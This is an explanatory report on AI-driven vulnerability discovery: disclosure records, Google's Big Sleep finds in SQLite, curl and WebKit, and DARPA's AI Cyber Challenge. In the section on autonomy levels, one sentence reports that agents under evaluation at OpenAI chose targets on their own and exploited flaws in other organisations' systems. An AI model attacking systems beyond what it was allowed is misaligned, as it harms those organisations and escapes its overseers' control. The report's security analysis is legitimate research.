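# Real vulnerabilities found by closed and open-weight AI models, and what they show about how far open models lag

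## How an AI-found vulnerability becomes a public record

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of AI models, now mostly large language models, to find security flaws in software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and traces its short history. Google's Big Sleep system reported previously unknown flaws in real programs in 2024, and in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that one of its models had found thousands of serious ones. Because defenders can repair these flaws and attackers can use them to break in, it matters who has the capable models and how long everyone else waits for an equivalent.

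Much of the evidence is public, because reporting and fixing a flaw usually leaves records such as an advisory, a credit or a catalogue entry. People set up this system to get software patched, so the facts it records about AI models are more or less incidental.

### Models, flaws and harnesses

Training a language model produces its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps those numbers private, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service, or not at all. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which made the thousands of finds. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Z.ai's GLM 5.3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

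A vulnerability is a flaw that people can use to break a program's security. The official definition, quoted in the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria*, requires harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a bug that only misaligns a button does not count. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about when someone finds it.

A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, splits up the work and checks the results. A log published by Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, shows that Big Sleep had a code browser and a debugger among its tools when it found its first real flaw, in the database engine SQLite. Every result therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Lbath and colleagues class even an openly available model as a private system if its harness is private,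 because outsiders could not repeat the work.

### One flaw from report to record

In the summer of 2025, Big Sleep found a flaw in curl, a program and code library that many applications use to transfer data over the internet. The flaw was in how curl handled cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store on visitors' computers. If a secure site had set a cookie and an unencrypted site with the same name then tried to replace it, curl could read past the end of a block of memory. It might then crash or wrongly let the unencrypted site overwrite the cookie.

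At this stage, the finder needs a proof of concept, which is an input or program that shows the flaw is real, usually by causing a crash. Without one, the maintainer has only a theory that the flaw exists. Nothing is public yet, and in this case the discovery date never became public.

Google reported the flaw to curl privately on 11 August 2025. Finders normally give the maintainer a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before they publish the details. Lbath and colleagues point out the assumption underneath: discovery is scarce, so nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. (That assumption has begun to wear thin. In October 2026 three parties reported one flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks.)

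Some finders now announce that they have reported a vulnerability before they release its details. Willis (2025) set out a trial policy for Project Zero, which Big Sleep also adopted. Within about a week of a report, Google publishes the name of the vendor or project, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. One entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list records a report to Apple about its macOS frameworks on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The list also names the finder, but it does not give readers enough information to judge whether the reported vulnerability is serious or even real.

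The maintainer makes that judgement. curl's security team accepted the report and rated the flaw Low, partly because an attacker would have to control the unencrypted site or intercept the connection between the user and the server, and could not choose what was in the memory beyond the boundary. The project reserved a catalogue number on 16 August. If it had rejected the report before then, the catalogue would have no entry for it, which is one reason outsiders can count accepted AI reports far more easily than rejected ones.

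Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote the patch. The project alerted Linux distributors on 5 September and released the fixed version on 10 September, together with its advisory, *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025). The release came 30 days after the report, well within the 90-day deadline. The advisory gives the report date and credits the finder with the line "Reported-by: Google Big Sleep". According to Google Project Zero (2019), the team normally waits 30 days after a fix before releasing details of its own finds, though it may agree to an earlier date to match a vendor's bulletin.

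The catalogue entry, CVE-2025-9086, followed on 12 September. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public list that gives each disclosed vulnerability a number. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the programme dates from 1999, and the MITRE corporation maintains it with federal sponsorship. Other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), issue most of the numbers. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) counted more than 530 of them. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* list software suppliers, open-source projects, researchers and bug bounty providers among them. curl is a CNA for its own code. If a supplier is not a CNA and will not request a number, the finder can apply to MITRE directly. The programme has also drawn up a pilot, the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, under which AI companies would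 become CNAs for the vulnerabilities their models find.

A CVE record has several dates, but none is the date of discovery. The CVE Program states in a disclaimer that the reserved date shows when someone set the number aside, which may not be when anyone found the flaw or told the vendor. The published date shows when the record entered the list. Dating the curl find from its CVE record, *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), puts it 32 days later than the report date in the advisory.

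Records also change. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added its own score to the record for CVE-2025-9086 on the day it was published, rating the flaw 7.5 out of 10, or High, while curl had rated it Low. In January 2026 a Debian developer reported in *CVE-2025-9086 introduced later than originally assessed?* (Henrique, 2026) that the flaw could not be triggered in an older release the advisory listed as vulnerable, and traced the problem to a later change. The record now lists that change as the origin, and the affected versions start at 8.13.0 instead of 7.31.0. CNAs can also reject a number they have reserved, and a vendor can dispute a record after publication.

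The record format has a credits field with defined roles, including finder, reporter, analyst (who validates the flaw) and tool. The curl record lists Google Big Sleep as the finder and Stenberg as the "remediation developer". Neither the record nor the advisory names the model that Big Sleep was running. Google did name the model for the SQLite find, Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it did so in a blog post.

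Many records credit no one, since the credit field is optional. The Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, signing as Greg KH (2026), in *Re*, told a security mailing list that most CNAs leave it empty, not least because people start squabbling when anyone tries to fill it in. Lbath and colleagues found that 43% of the 2026 records named a finder and fewer than 3% named an AI system. Researchers comparing closed and open-weight models can therefore use the catalogue to confirm that a flaw was real and to get some dates, but they nearly always have to learn which model found it from whoever ran the model.

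### Four things that people call "AI found it"

Even a credit that names an AI doesn't show how much of the work the AI did. Lbath and colleagues rate systems from A0 to A5 based on what a human still has to do, using a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation.

At A4, an agent is given a program to examine, then plans the search, reads the code, runs tests and delivers its findings without help. At A5, the agent also chooses its own targets. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI chose targets without anyone's direction, and found and exploited unknown flaws in other organisations' systems.

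More often, an expert reviews the agent's findings before the maintainer sees them. In August 2025, a Google spokesperson said in a statement carried by Slashdot that Big Sleep found and reproduced each vulnerability without human intervention, and that a human expert checked each one before Google reported it. Lbath and colleagues still count this as A4 because the check comes after the agent's work. That choice is defensible, but it means the maintainer's acceptance rate measures the agent and the expert together. It can also change which result counts as the first. Their earliest A4 result, from June 2025, belongs to XBOW, a company whose staff reviewed its agent's reports before submission. Without XBOW, the first A4 result dates from August.

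When a person uses a chatbot to look for vulnerabilities, the person picks the suspicious code, asks questions and follows up the answers, while the model advises (A1) or carries out specific steps on request (A2). A flaw in Apache's ActiveMQ messaging software may have been found this way. According to the blog post *The First CVE Wave* (2026), the researcher Naveen Sunkavally credits Anthropic's Claude with the discovery, but a credit like that could refer to a single helpful answer or a night of unattended searching.

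Finally, a model can guide a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large amounts of random or mutated input to make it crash. The model may suggest promising inputs or write fuzz targets, short programs that direct the input to one part of the code, but the fuzzer produces the crash. Lbath and colleagues place such work at A2, and in 2024 most uses of language models in the field were prescribed steps like these.

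Mixing these meanings would make any comparison over time unreliable. On Lbath and colleagues' map, open-weight models first contributed to real finds in July 2024, at A2, through a fuzzer. The first open-weight agent that worked unattended and whose reports were mostly valid appears in April 2026. Either could be called "the first vulnerability found by an open-weight model", but they are 21 months apart.

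### Lag depends on the threshold

The lag between the two kinds of model is a difference between two dates:

lag = T_open − T_closed

T_closed is the date when a closed model first reached some threshold, and T_open is the date when an open-weight model first reached the same threshold. Nearly all the difficulty in measuring the lag between these dates is in establishing that both models reached the same threshold.

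Suppose, with invented dates, that someone tracks three thresholds up to 1 December 2026.

| Invented threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmed zero-day in a widely used library | 1 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 6 months |
| At least 90 of 100 reports confirmed | 1 June 2025 | 1 July 2026 | 13 months |
| A serious flaw in code that experts have audited for ten years | 1 April 2026 | none yet | at least 8 months |

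The same history supports a lag of either six or thirteen months for open-weight models. The eight months in the last row is only a minimum, and it grows each day until an open-weight model succeeds. Concluding that this lag is shorter than thirteen months would be a mistake. Dropping the row because it has no second date would be a worse one, since that would remove exactly the tasks on which open-weight models are doing badly.

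Real data show the same pattern. For discovery by unattended agents, Lbath and colleagues set a threshold that most reports hold up, and found that the first open-weight system reached it 9.9 months after the first system of any kind. The lag was 13.7 months when reports had to hold up about as often as an expert's. Both figures rest on very few events. Excluding the earliest source at one end or the other changes the 9.9 months to anywhere from 7.8 to 15.9, and the 13.7 months to a minimum of 5. In May 2026, a closed model reached expert-level results on code that specialists and fuzzers had already examined for years. No open-weight model had done so by 7 November, so that lag is at least about six months.

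The two dates also have to be of the same kind. Going by the curl timings, comparing a closed model's report date with an open-weight model's CVE publication date would add a month of lag unrelated to either model.

### Precision, and the flaws nobody counts

Several of these thresholds depend on precision, the share of reported flaws that turn out to be real. If 45 of a system's 50 reports describe real vulnerabilities, its precision is 90%. In June 2025, XBOW's precision was 72% across 886 closed reports on the bug bounty platform HackerOne.

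The share of reported vulnerabilities that count as valid depends on who judges them. *The First CVE Wave* says that Claude Mythos Preview initially reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and that Stenberg, curl's maintainer, found only one valid. Five reports are too few to establish a rate. Still, a finder often confirms a vulnerability because something crashed or looked wrong, while a maintainer also asks whether an attacker could gain anything from it.

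Recall is the share of the real flaws present that a system finds. It can be measured in a test with planted or already known flaws, because the organisers have a list of the flaws and can count the misses. Real code has no such list, so if a system reports nine genuine flaws in a browser, the browser may have contained ten or a thousand. Other people will later find some of the flaws the system missed, but this will never reveal the total. Lbath and colleagues therefore grade systems on precision, which can be measured by checking every report a system delivers.

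However, precision alone can make an overly cautious agent look good. An agent that reports one obvious flaw and stops has perfect precision, and so does one that reports five hundred real flaws and no false ones. Lbath and colleagues therefore ask finders to publish how many programs they searched and how many reports they sent. Without the number of programs searched, it is hard to tell why a model has no credit for a flaw. If a flaw is credited to a closed model and never to an open-weight one, the open-weight models may have missed it, or nobody may have used one to search that code.

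## Google's Big Sleep

The public record of vulnerabilities found by closed models starts with Big Sleep, an agent that Project Zero runs with Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Google announced the first real vulnerability the agent found in November 2024 and now lists dozens on a public tracker, but it has published much less about the models used to find them.

### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Big Sleep began as Project Naptime, which Project Zero had been developing since mid-2023. Glazunov and Brand (2024) described it in June 2024 and criticized how people were then testing language models. In CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta, a model received the source code of a small C++ program and had to reply with only an input that would break it. The model had no room to reason, and it could not run the program or learn from a failed attempt, which human researchers spend most of their time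 doing.

Naptime gives the model a codebase and four tools. A code browser lets the model look up a function and find every place that refers to it. A Python tool runs scripts in isolation, for calculations or building complex inputs. A debugger runs the target program on a chosen input and lets the model pause it to inspect values. A reporting tool lets the model declare success or give up.

When the model declares success, a separate component called the controller checks whether the agreed result, typically a crash, has occurred. Google compiles the target with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory, so errors that might otherwise go unnoticed cause crashes. The controller rejects even a plausible theory if testing it produces no crash. The automatic check also makes it practical to run many independent attempts and keep the ones that work. Glazunov and Brand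 had hoped that a model would weigh several theories within one attempt, but found this highly inefficient.

The harness made a large difference on Meta's buffer overflow tests, in which the model has to exploit a program that writes past the end of a block of memory. A score of 1 means the model solved every test.

| Model | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
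|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The scores in the first column badly understate GPT-4 Turbo's ability. The same harness barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's results, and Glazunov and Brand concluded that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can use the tools. But that conclusion depends on details of the set-up. When they added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72.

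In a second group of tests, models had to crash a program by triggering a more complex memory error. Some of the programs also had an easy way to crash them that Meta had not intended, which inflated the scores. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

All four models were closed. The pair also tried models from Mistral, a French company that releases many of its models with open weights, but could not get the multi-step set-up to work reliably through Mistral's service. The first published test of this harness therefore does not compare closed models with open-weight ones, though this may have had little to do with how good the open-weight models were.

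### The first find, in SQLite

By autumn 2024 Naptime had become Big Sleep, and its team tried it on SQLite, which a great many applications use. Earlier that year, a team in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, had found a bug in SQLite, and Google Project Zero wanted to see whether Big Sleep could find a more serious one.

The team used variant analysis, which means starting from a known bug or recent fix and looking for similar mistakes nearby. Attackers were still exploiting variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and fuzzers were evidently missing them. Starting from a known bug also made the task easier for the models of the time, because it replaced an open-ended search with a concrete theory that "there is probably another similar one somewhere".

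Google's researchers prepared the search by collecting recent changes to SQLite's code and removing the trivial ones. They gave the agent the description and text of a change and asked it to look through the current code for related problems that the change had not fixed.

The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro. It started from a large change to how SQLite handles query conditions on virtual tables, which can be queried like ordinary tables but have contents produced by code. The agent first adapted a test that came with the change, but this failed because the test needed an extension missing from Google's build. The agent then searched the source for an available virtual table, chose one that generates a series of numbers, and wrote queries for it until the program crashed.

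The crash came from a different bug than the one the agent had been pursuing. The agent's explanations were vague before the crash and much better afterwards, when it had a concrete failure to examine. The bug was also only loosely related to the change that started the search, so "variant" describes the search better than the bug. Google Project Zero points out that such loose connections are common when humans do variant analysis.

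The flaw was a stack buffer underflow, in which the program wrote to memory just before the start of a temporary storage area. SQLite numbers the columns in a query's conditions and uses −1 as a special value for the row identifier. One function did not allow for it. The function subtracted one, got −2, and used that as a position in a list, so it wrote before the list began. In Google's tests of a release build, this overwrote part of a pointer (a stored memory address) that the function was about to use. An attacker could probably have exploited this.

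The flaw was easier for the agent to notice because Google had given it a test build with extra internal checks switched on, and one of those checks stopped the program as soon as the number went out of range. The agent's closing summary correctly traced the failed check to the special value, and Google Project Zero thought the summary was almost ready to send. The researchers reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. The flaw had not yet appeared in an official release, so no users were exposed.

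Years of fuzzing had missed a bug that one short query could trigger, mostly because the fuzzers were not running the code that contained it. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, tested SQLite without the number-series extension. Another fuzz target contained an older copy of the function that did not have the bug. The team then ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on the same program the agent had used, with sample inputs that included the relevant keywords. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours.

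That is a real but limited advantage for the agent. AFL works poorly on database queries because most random changes make a query invalid. Google Project Zero itself thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

The Big Sleep team believed its discovery was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. The qualifiers matter because the contest bug in SQLite came first but was less serious. Lbath and colleagues place Big Sleep and Protect AI's Vulnhuntr among the first agents of 2024 that could plan a whole search. They rate such agents A3 on their scale, meaning that a person still prepares each target or steps in when the agent gets stuck. That fits Big Sleep's run, in which people had chosen the code changes for the agent to examine.

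### A flaw that attackers may have found first

In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, writes that Big Sleep discovered another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, while it was "known only to threat actors" and at risk of being exploited. Walker believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled a real attack of this kind.

A Google spokesperson gave a fuller account in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's threat intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day, but could not identify the vulnerability. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. If this is right, Big Sleep rediscovered a flaw that somebody else had already found.

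The flaw was real. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* explains that a query could contain more aggregate terms (such as sums and counts) than there were columns available, which corrupted memory. SQLite released a fix in late June 2025. Google is the only source for the story about the attackers. It would not identify them or describe the clues, and it refused SecurityWeek's request for technical details. SecurityWeek also found no public reports of attackers exploiting any SQLite flaw, though such reports are incomplete and a foiled attack might not produce any.

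The missing clues matter more for measuring AI than the attackers' names. The agent would have had much less work to do if a clue pointed to one SQLite function than if it only suggested a database flaw. Without knowing how specific the clues were, nobody can set an equivalent task for an open-weight model, so the find is a poor threshold for measuring how far open models lag.

### Twenty finds, then 87

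In early August 2025 Google announced 20 more vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* named two affected projects, the video and audio library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* listed others in printer software, a small JavaScript engine and the Redis database, and said the vulnerabilities came from a large-scale run of the agent. Google gave all 20 the same priority for fixing and rated their impact from low to high. It withheld the details because maintainers had not yet fixed the vulnerabilities.

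Big Sleep's main advance over its SQLite work was finding vulnerabilities in a wider range of programs. Human involvement also appears to have moved from the start of the process to an expert check at the end, as Google no longer described any role for people in the search itself.

Outside vendors confirmed some of the later finds. Expert Insights' *Google AI Agent Identifies Vulnerabilities In Apple's Safari WebKit* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Apple fixed five flaws in WebKit, Safari's browser engine, that could crash the browser or corrupt memory. Apple's release notes credit Google Big Sleep, according to BTW Media. This credit is better evidence than an announcement from Google because Apple had to examine the reports and change its own product.

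On 31 October 2026, Lbath and colleagues counted 87 reported vulnerabilities on the Big Sleep tracker, of which 82 (94%) were fixed. Project Zero's reports from 2019 to 2021, before it had any such agent, had a 93% fix rate (351 of 376). By comparison, maintainers had fixed 5% of the reports Anthropic sent directly and 25% of those an outside firm reviewed first.

Big Sleep's 94% fix rate shows that nearly everything Google chose to list was worth a maintainer's time, but it doesn't show that Big Sleep is far more accurate than Anthropic's models. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in their targets and in the severity, validity and age of their reports. Google sent a modest number of selected reports, while Anthropic sent thousands, and a valid report can go unfixed because a maintainer is busy. The fix rate also doesn't measure the agent's own precision, since Google's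 expert had already filtered the reports.

The tracker also misses part of Big Sleep's work. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the agent found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code in 2025. It now runs every 24 hours on new changes to the browser, alongside CodeMender, an agent that writes security patches. In May 2026 alone, this process stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before they reached users. Google promises to document every security bug that reaches Chrome's stable version, but bugs caught earlier may leave no public record. The tracker grew by 67 entries in the fifteen months after the first 20, but that pace is a poor measure of how many flaws the agent can find.

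### Which Gemini found which flaw

Google has named an exact model for only one of the finds above.

| Find | Date | Model named |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite stack buffer underflow | Reported October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| SQLite, CVE-2025-6965 | Fixed June 2025 | None |
| First 20 on the tracker | Announced August 2025 | "Powered by Gemini", no version |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code | 2025 | None |
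| WebKit in Safari | Fixed November 2025 | None; Apple credits Google Big Sleep |

Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president for security engineering, described Big Sleep as "powered by Gemini" in an announcement reported in TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*. Her description shows that a Google model was involved, but not which one. The date isn't a safe basis for guessing the version, because Naptime could run on any model from the start and a long search may have used more than one.

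Chrome's newer work makes attribution even harder. In early 2026, its security team built a separate harness, initially around Gemini, and found a flaw that had been in the browser for more than 13 years. The team later added support for open-weight models to combine the strengths of both kinds. A Chrome bug credited to Google's AI after that change could have come from an open-weight model, a closed one, or a combination, and Google does not give a breakdown.

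### Using the finds as dates

The SQLite underflow shows that by early October 2024, a closed model in a purpose-built harness, starting from a recent code change, had found a previously unknown and probably exploitable flaw in widely used software. Closed models may have been capable of this earlier, since Glazunov and Brand had already tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in Google's harness by June, at least three months before the find. If that model could have succeeded in June, T_closed is too late and the measured lag is too short. A similar delay before somebody tries a capable open-weight model would make the measured lag too long.

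It is harder to tell how much of the success was due to the model, because Google Project Zero published no results for other models on the same SQLite changes. The benchmark scores suggest that a much weaker model would have struggled even with all the tools, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro would have achieved very little without them. The best open-weight model of October 2024 might also have found the bug using Google's harness, but the scores are not enough to settle this.

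It is also impossible to calculate Big Sleep's success rate. Google Project Zero says it collected "a number of" recent changes to SQLite, without saying how many, and describes one successful run without counting the failures. The tracker leaves out the programs that Big Sleep searched without finding anything.

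## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025, asking teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws, so outsiders can count those the systems missed as well as those they found, which they can't do with Big Sleep's tracker. Seven systems competed in the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. All seven relied on closed models, and one also used an open-weight model for a small part of its patching.

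The fullest account is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. They had the systems' source code, the competition database and answers from every team. Many of them built the winning system, and others worked for two other finalists or for the organiser. They report failures openly, including the winner's, but nobody outside the competition has done a comparable analysis.

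### How the final worked

DARPA's earlier contest for autonomous systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, used simplified programs on an artificial platform, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper by AIxCC's winning team. AIxCC used real projects, including curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the Java PDF library PDFBox. The organisers modelled most of the flaws on old, publicly known ones but wrote them by hand so that a model could not recall them from its training data. A few were genuine flaws that turned up while the organisers were preparing the challenges.

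The scored part of the final had 48 challenges from 24 code repositories, with 63 flaws between them, 40 in C and 23 in Java. In 16 challenges, the systems received a whole program and a flaw could be anywhere in it. In the other 32, they received a particular change to the code and had to find what it had broken, much as Google's researchers had given Big Sleep recent changes to SQLite. Some challenges contained no planted flaw and were included only to see whether the systems would find real ones.

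The systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. They had 12 hours for each whole program and 6 hours for each code change. Every team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for language models.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of concept for a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on a warning from a code-analysis tool | 0.5 to 1 |
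| Bundle that links the items above for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Proofs of concept, patches and verdicts lost value over time, and a last-minute submission earned half of its full value. A patch was worth three times as much as a proof of concept, so the final ranking measures repair more than discovery. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, only 79.6 of which came from finding flaws.

Wrong submissions also cost points. On each challenge, the organisers multiplied a team's total by a factor that depended on r, the share of its submissions that were correct. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues give fit this formula:

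multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A system that is correct 90% of the time loses almost no points, while one that is correct 50% of the time loses about 6%, and at 40% the loss is about 13%. Being wrong half the time therefore barely lowers a system's score, though it would soon exhaust a volunteer maintainer. The penalty still affected the prizes. Theori, a security company, had more points than Trail of Bits before the penalty, but only 32% of its patches were correct, and it dropped to third place.

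### 54 planted flaws found, out of 63

Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Press reports, including one from Cybersecurity Dive, give the total number of planted flaws as 70, which makes the success rates 77% for finding and 61% for patching. That total appears in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, which covers 53 challenges in 28 repositories. DARPA's written results and Zhang and colleagues both give 63.

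The difference comes from five challenges that the organisers left out of the scoring because they had no fuzz targets. These came from OpenSSL, which also appears among the scored challenges, and four other projects. Adding those four to the 24 scored repositories gives DARPA's 28. The seven extra flaws were therefore almost certainly in the unscored challenges. Measured against the scored set, the systems found 86% of the flaws and patched 68%.

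Those are combined figures that no single system matched. Team Atlanta's system had 43 accepted proofs of concept, some possibly for flaws that nobody had planted. Still, the systems had improved since the 2024 semifinal. According to DARPA (2024), a larger field in that round found 22 planted flaws, patched 15 and discovered the real SQLite bug that later prompted Google's team to search SQLite.

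The reported number of real flaws found in the final has risen since DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java. The maintainers had found and fixed one of the C flaws in parallel. CyberScoop reported that the systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, with 12 of those flaws patched. A daily.dev summary of a post by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gives 27 confirmed flaws. The count most likely rose because the organisers kept checking crashes after the event.

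Most of these real flaws were fairly modest. Of the 15 Java flaws that Zhang and colleagues list, 14 made the program run out of memory or stack space, which usually lets an attacker do little more than crash it. The ten in C include four integer overflows, a memory leak and only two buffer overflows, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. Fuzzers readily find crashes like most of these, so the 25 flaws are weak evidence of what the language models contributed.

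### The models each team used

The table shows how much each team spent, in thousands of dollars, on each company's models during the final, according to Zhang and colleagues. Reports on the competition name specific model versions for Trail of Bits and Theori, though both teams also sent smaller amounts of work to other models.

| Team and system | Final score | Points for finding flaws | Closed models (spending, $ thousands) | Open-weight models |
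|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta, Atlantis | 392.8 | 79.6 | Claude (20.0), OpenAI models (6.6), Gemini (2.8), Grok 3 (under 0.1) | Fine-tuned Llama, for patching |
| Trail of Bits, Buttercup | 219.4 | 52.4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (20.6), GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini (0.6) | None |
| Theori, RoboDuck | 210.7 | 54.3 | o3 and o4-mini (8.2), Claude Sonnet 4 (3.1), Gemini (0.2) | None |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 52.3 | Claude (7.5), OpenAI models (3.1), Gemini (1.6) | None |
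| Shellphish, Artiphishell | 135.9 | 47.8 | Claude (2.6), OpenAI models (0.4) | None |
| 42-b3yond-6ug, BugBuster | 105.0 | 70.1 | Claude (0.7), OpenAI models (0.4) | None |
| Lacrosse, Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | OpenAI models (0.4), Claude (0.3), Gemini (under 0.1) | None |

About 94% of the money went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic alone received roughly 70%. The organisers' usage logs list 20 named models, all closed at the time, and a category for custom models.

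Two teams fine-tuned open-weight models (trained them further on their own examples), but only Team Atlanta used one in the final. Before its system, Atlantis, wrote a patch, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama helped pick out the code that the patch-writing model needed to see. The Llama model did not look for flaws. In the logs, which are incomplete, custom models account for only about 3 million of Atlantis's roughly 4.7 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

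### Fuzzing, engineering and the language models

Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzers on the same flaws to see how much of the task needed a language model. They used 16 processor cores for up to six hours on each fuzz target known to lead to a flaw, and repeated the experiment three times, for a total of 8,906 CPU-hours. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws.

The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where the inputs are often structured documents that random changes break. The organisers made some of the C flaws easy to find because those flaws were meant to test patching. The fuzzers also had the advantage of being pointed at targets known to lead to a flaw, although a longer run might have found more.

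The finalists together found 54 flaws. The fuzzers had missed 22 of these, 8 in C and 14 in Java, while a fuzzer could have found the other 32. Of the 22, 15 were in challenges that supplied a code change, which gave a strong hint about where to look.

The language models seem to have helped most when an input had to meet exact conditions to reach the faulty code. For example, a program might check for a certain text pattern or decompress the input before running the code with the planted flaw. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random gets almost no feedback on whether it is getting closer to a suitable input. The teams' systems often had a language model read the conditions in the source code and write a short Python script to produce one. The models were less reliable when the input had to go through several cryptographic steps, because small errors built up.

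Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the advantage over fuzzing to the language models. Their best evidence is that Trail of Bits, Theori and FuzzingBrain added little besides language models to basic fuzzing, yet all three found flaws that the fuzzers had missed. The inference is reasonable, but nobody measured the models' contribution by removing them from a finalist's system or replacing them with weaker ones.

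The team 42-b3yond-6ug built its system around conventional fuzzing and program analysis, and used language models for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs for the fuzzers. It spent $1,100 on models, a twentieth of what Trail of Bits spent, and still earned more points for finding flaws than any team except Atlanta. It came sixth overall largely because a software bug stopped it from submitting most of its patches.

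Failures like that one affected the ranking more than anything else. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring partway through the final, most likely because the compiled files for a Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. After Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory, the system did little except submit more than 1,200 proofs of concept for one flaw. Shellphish had set its model budget incorrectly. Atlantis owed much of its lead to running throughout the final, though it silently failed on every challenge from one Java project.

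This also makes it harder to tell whether spending led to success. The teams rank in the same order by model spending as by final score, except that Theori and FuzzingBrain are swapped. Comparing the prize winners, Trail of Bits (2025) also noted that the top two had spent the most on model queries. Buying more model time may have helped, but a system that runs for six days will spend and score more than one that crashes on the third day.

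Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably combined ordinary fuzzing with a minimal patching agent would have finished in the top three. The patching agent in their test ran on a closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If they are right, we can infer very little about the differences between the finalists' models from the differences in their scores, because a stable system with a weaker model could have outscored one that had a stronger model but ran out of disk space.

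### Why the finalists used so few open-weight models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI collaborated with DARPA on the competition. Cybersecurity Dive reported that AI companies gave the teams engineering help and more than $1 million in model credits. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025), written when the planned budgets were smaller, describes an AI budget specifically for calls to commercial models and a separate computing budget for servers and graphics processors.

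A team that wanted to use an open-weight model would therefore have had to use its computing budget to rent hardware and keep the model running, while credits for some of the strongest closed models went unused. The seven teams spent only about $79,000 of the $350,000 in credits available, so the low price of open-weight models, one of their main attractions elsewhere, mattered little here.

The rules did not forbid open-weight models. DARPA's *AIxCC Procedures & Scoring Guide* (2025) has a section on custom models and their licences, and Team Atlanta used a custom model. Zhang and colleagues say the competition gave teams little reason to do this. Fine-tuning was expensive and uncertain, and suitable training data was hard to get, while writing prompts for a leading commercial model was more predictable.

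The teams' choices are some evidence that experienced engineers in 2025 expected closed models to do better. The first prize was $4 million, so the teams had good reason to use whatever worked best. They also left more than half of their computing budget unspent, partly because of crashes, which suggests that hardware costs were not the only obstacle to using open models. But closed models were already paid for when the teams chose, and the teams published no head-to-head test on the competition's tasks.

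The final showed that by August 2025, unattended systems built on closed models could find most of the planted flaws in a varied set of real projects, at least when they used fuzzers and their results were pooled. That date can be used to measure the lag, but the final provides no matching date for open-weight models because nobody entered a system that used one to search for flaws.

### What the systems found afterwards

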